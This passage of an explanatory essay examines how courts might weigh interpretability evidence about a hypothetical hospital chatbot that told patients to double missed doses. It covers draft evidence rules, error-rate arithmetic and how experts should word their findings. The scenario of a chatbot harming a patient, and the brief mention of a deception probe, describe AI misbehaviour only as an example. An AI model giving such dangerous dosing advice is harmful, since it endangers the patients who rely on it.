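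LexVisio (2026), an expert-referral company, gave October 15 as the date of the meeting with the technology experts. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that judges were still considering changes to the evidence rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have announced whether it will publish or abandon the redraft. A federal judge in the hospital case would therefore have to apply the existing rules.

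### When an AI agent does the analysis

Suppose the patient's lawyers use an AI agent to investigate the chatbot, and it produces a report that attributes the failure to the vendor's documents. If an analyst checks the agent's experiments and testifies to a conclusion that relies on them, Rule 702 already applies, and the analyst has to justify trusting the agent. If the lawyers instead offer the report through a paralegal who typed in the request, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, and Rule 707 is meant for that situation.

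The redraft would not cover the log of the chatbot's conversation with the patient, because her lawyers would offer it to show what the chatbot told her, not as an opinion. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An agent that decides which cause to report fits that definition, but a short program that copies one activation and records the output probably doesn't. A language model that labels features might fit, and jurors may remember its labels better than the measurements.

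Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes closing the gap differently, by extending the hearsay rule to what an AI system "told" a witness. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the change would not exclude all AI statements, because courts could use the existing hearsay framework to decide which to admit. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

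The vendor can't cross-examine an auditing agent, but it can run the agent again, which is a partial substitute. Suppose it runs the agent 20 times on the same chatbot, and the agent attributes the failure to the documents 11 times, attributes it to the hospital's instructions six times, and finds no cause three times. Jurors who heard about only one of the 11 runs would think the conclusion was much firmer than it was. The committee's draft note would allow an opponent to challenge an AI's conclusion with its earlier inconsistent ones, and the same reasoning should extend to later runs. If the lawyers ran the agent several times themselves, they should disclose every report, not just the one they prefer.

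### Does anyone have to understand the method?

Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. But the proponent may overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue for a stricter rule, under which the government would have to justify using a black box against a defendant. They say judges wrongly assume that they must give up understanding to get accuracy, when models simple enough for people to follow can do as well as black boxes or better on the kinds of data that criminal courts use. A defendant who can follow the calculation can also spot a wrong input in their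 own case, which an average error rate would not reveal.

The philosopher Juan Durán has defended the opposite view. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), he and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting a computation they cannot follow if they have good evidence that it is usually right, such as validation, robustness checks and a record of past successes and failures. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the argument to medical AI in 2021, but added that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify acting on it. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. For example, they prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain.

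Garrett and Rudin's argument has less force against the chatbot, which nobody can replace with a simpler model after the patient has bled, but it does apply to the analyst's choice of tool. If suppressing one direction is as accurate as using a second network to describe the activations in prose, the analyst should choose suppression, because the vendor's expert can follow and challenge each step. Rudin has also argued that an explanation added to a black box afterwards cannot be completely faithful to it, since a completely faithful one would be the original model. This objection is serious for anyone who claims to have explained the whole chatbot, but less serious for an analyst who claims only that changing one value changes one kind of advice.

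Each side needs the other's evidence. An error rate is weak evidence about the method's accuracy on the hospital's chatbot unless the test models resembled the chatbot in the ways that affect accuracy, and identifying those ways requires understanding the method. But an analyst can understand the full derivation of an influence function without knowing whether its approximations hold in a language model. The committee's compromise is therefore sensible, provided the low error rate comes from similar cases. Its main weakness is that the draft note doesn't specify how low the rate must be.

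### Working through the hospital case

Suppose the patient sues the vendor, and her analyst uses a method that gives a yes-or-no result on whether the update's documents caused the bad advice. (The numbers here are invented.) Based on the other evidence, such as the log and the timing of the update, there is a 30% chance that the documents were the cause. In blind tests, the method returned "yes" for 60% of the chatbots where the documents were the cause (its hit rate) and for 20% of the chatbots where something else was the cause (its false-alarm rate). In the hospital case, it returns "yes."

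In 1,000 such incidents, the documents would be the cause in 300, and the method would correctly blame them in 180. It would also wrongly blame them in 140 of the other 700. So 180 of its 320 accusations would be right:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

If the false-alarm rate is 30%, the wrong accusations rise from 140 to 210:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

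The patient's claim would meet the preponderance standard with the first rate but not the second, even though the chatbot is the same. To meet the standard, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 26%.

A small study could not show which side of that line the method is on. If the 20% false-alarm rate came from ten false alarms in 50 trials, its upper 95% bound would be about 32%, and at that rate the probability would be 45%. With 40 false alarms in 200 trials, the bound would be about 25%, and the probability would stay barely above half. Even the larger study's bound accounts only for chance, not for differences between the test chatbots and the hospital's.

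The starting figure matters just as much. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a 20% chance beforehand becomes 43%, and a 50% chance becomes 75%. An expert on language models has no special knowledge of, say, whether a hospital employee edited the standing instructions that week. It is therefore better for the expert to report how much the finding should change the odds, whatever they were:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

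A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the odds become 9 to 7, which is 56% again.

Suppose the analyst adds an influence ranking with the same hit and false-alarm rates, and it also identifies the documents as the cause. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the odds triple again, to 27 to 7, or 79%. But the same thing might mislead both methods, such as a leaflet that discusses double doses only to warn against them. Suppose the ranking agrees with the feature analysis 80% of the time when the feature analysis has correctly identified the documents as the cause, and 50% of the time when it has done so wrongly. The odds then increase by a factor of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which brings the probability to 67%. An expert who claims 79% needs evidence that the two methods' errors are unrelated.

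Removing the documents and retraining the chatbot could settle much more. Suppose that repeated runs show that retraining stops the bad advice 90% of the time when the documents caused it, and 2% of the time when they didn't. These are the probabilities that the documents were the cause, before and after that experiment:

| Evidence before retraining | Before | If the advice stops | If the advice continues |
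|---|---|---|---|
| No internal reading | 30% | 95% | 4% |
| Reading with a 20% false-alarm rate | 56% | 98% | 12% |
| Reading with a 30% false-alarm rate | 46% | 97% | 8% |

Without retraining, whether the false-alarm rate is 20% or 30% could decide the case, and the parties could spend months arguing about it. After retraining, the difference changes the answer by less than four percentage points, and the patient would have a strong case even without the reading. If the advice continues after retraining, the analyst still has to consider whether another batch taught the same rule before fully ruling out the documents.

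### Wording the conclusion

Experts can spoil sound work by overstating it. In 2016 the national commission on forensic science advised experts to drop the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which has no agreed scientific meaning, and the Justice Department told its own examiners to stop using it. Interpretability has its own tempting phrases:

| Avoid | Better |
|---|---|
| "The feature 'make up for missed doses' caused the advice." | "Suppressing feature 4,812 reduced double-dose answers from 60% to 8% on 200 new questions. Suppressing random directions had almost no effect. The feature's name is my interpretation." |
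| "This is a validated method." | "The method wrongly blamed the documents in 10 of 50 blind tests, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 32%. All 50 faults were planted, and I have not tested it on natural ones." |
| "There is a 56% chance that the documents caused the overdose." | "The method is about three times as likely to blame the documents when they are the cause as when they are not. How likely they were to begin with depends on other evidence." |
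| "We ruled out every other cause." | "I tested the standing instructions and the reference material. I did not test the data behind the original model." |
| "The chatbot knew that its advice was dangerous." | "A deception probe gave this answer a high score, but it also gave high scores to correct warnings about double doses." |

The better reports give the other side something to challenge, which is part of their purpose. A vendor's lawyer can ask why the analyst never tested the original model's data, but can do little to challenge a witness who only insists that the method is validated.

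An expert who calls a result "consistent with" one explanation should also say how often the same result would appear under the rival explanation, or say that nobody knows. For example, a strong "missed doses" feature is consistent with the documents having caused the advice, but it is equally consistent with the hospital's instructions having caused it, because the patient had missed a dose either way.

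### What the board could write and what the court could hear

If the 56% reading were its only evidence, an accident board using the ATSB's threshold of 66% could not call the documents a contributing factor. It could write that the updated chatbot often told patients to double a missed dose, and that investigators had not determined whether the vendor's documents or the hospital's instructions caused this. It could also list the documents as a factor that increased risk, tell the vendor to check them for dosing errors, and recommend that the hospital send all dosing questions to a pharmacist.

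If retraining without the documents stopped the advice, the board could name those documents in its finding of probable cause. It might also find that the vendor released the update without testing it on questions about missed doses. That finding would need separate evidence from release records and interviews, because no experiment on the model can show what the vendor's staff did or failed to do.

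A court could hear about the suppression experiment if the analyst had used the right version and proper controls. It could hear the method's result on the documents if the judge found the blind tests sound and similar enough to the case, and if the expert reported the error rates with the result. The retraining results would have the best chance of admission, though a judge would still want to know who chose the runs and whether the vendor's expert could repeat them.

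None of these rulings depends on whether the calculation comes out above 50%. The judge's decision is easy to confuse with the jury's because both apply the standard "more likely than not". The judge applies it to the expert's facts, method and application of the method, while the jury applies it to the claim that the documents caused the advice. Furman reports that in May the committee proposed writing the judge's standard into Rule 104, which governs such preliminary questions.

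A reading that leaves the probability at 46% can therefore be admissible. It is relevant because it raised the probability from 30%, and the patient may have other evidence, such as an email in which one of the vendor's engineers worried about the new documents. If she has nothing else, the judge may rule that no reasonable jury could find for her, but that ruling is about whether her evidence is sufficient, not whether the jury may hear it.

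A reading that produces 56% can likewise be inadmissible, for instance if the hit and false-alarm rates came from small research models and the expert cannot explain why they should apply to the hospital's chatbot. An analyst who reran the update with the wrong standing instructions could not rely even on the 98% from retraining, because that figure would apply to a chatbot the patient never used.
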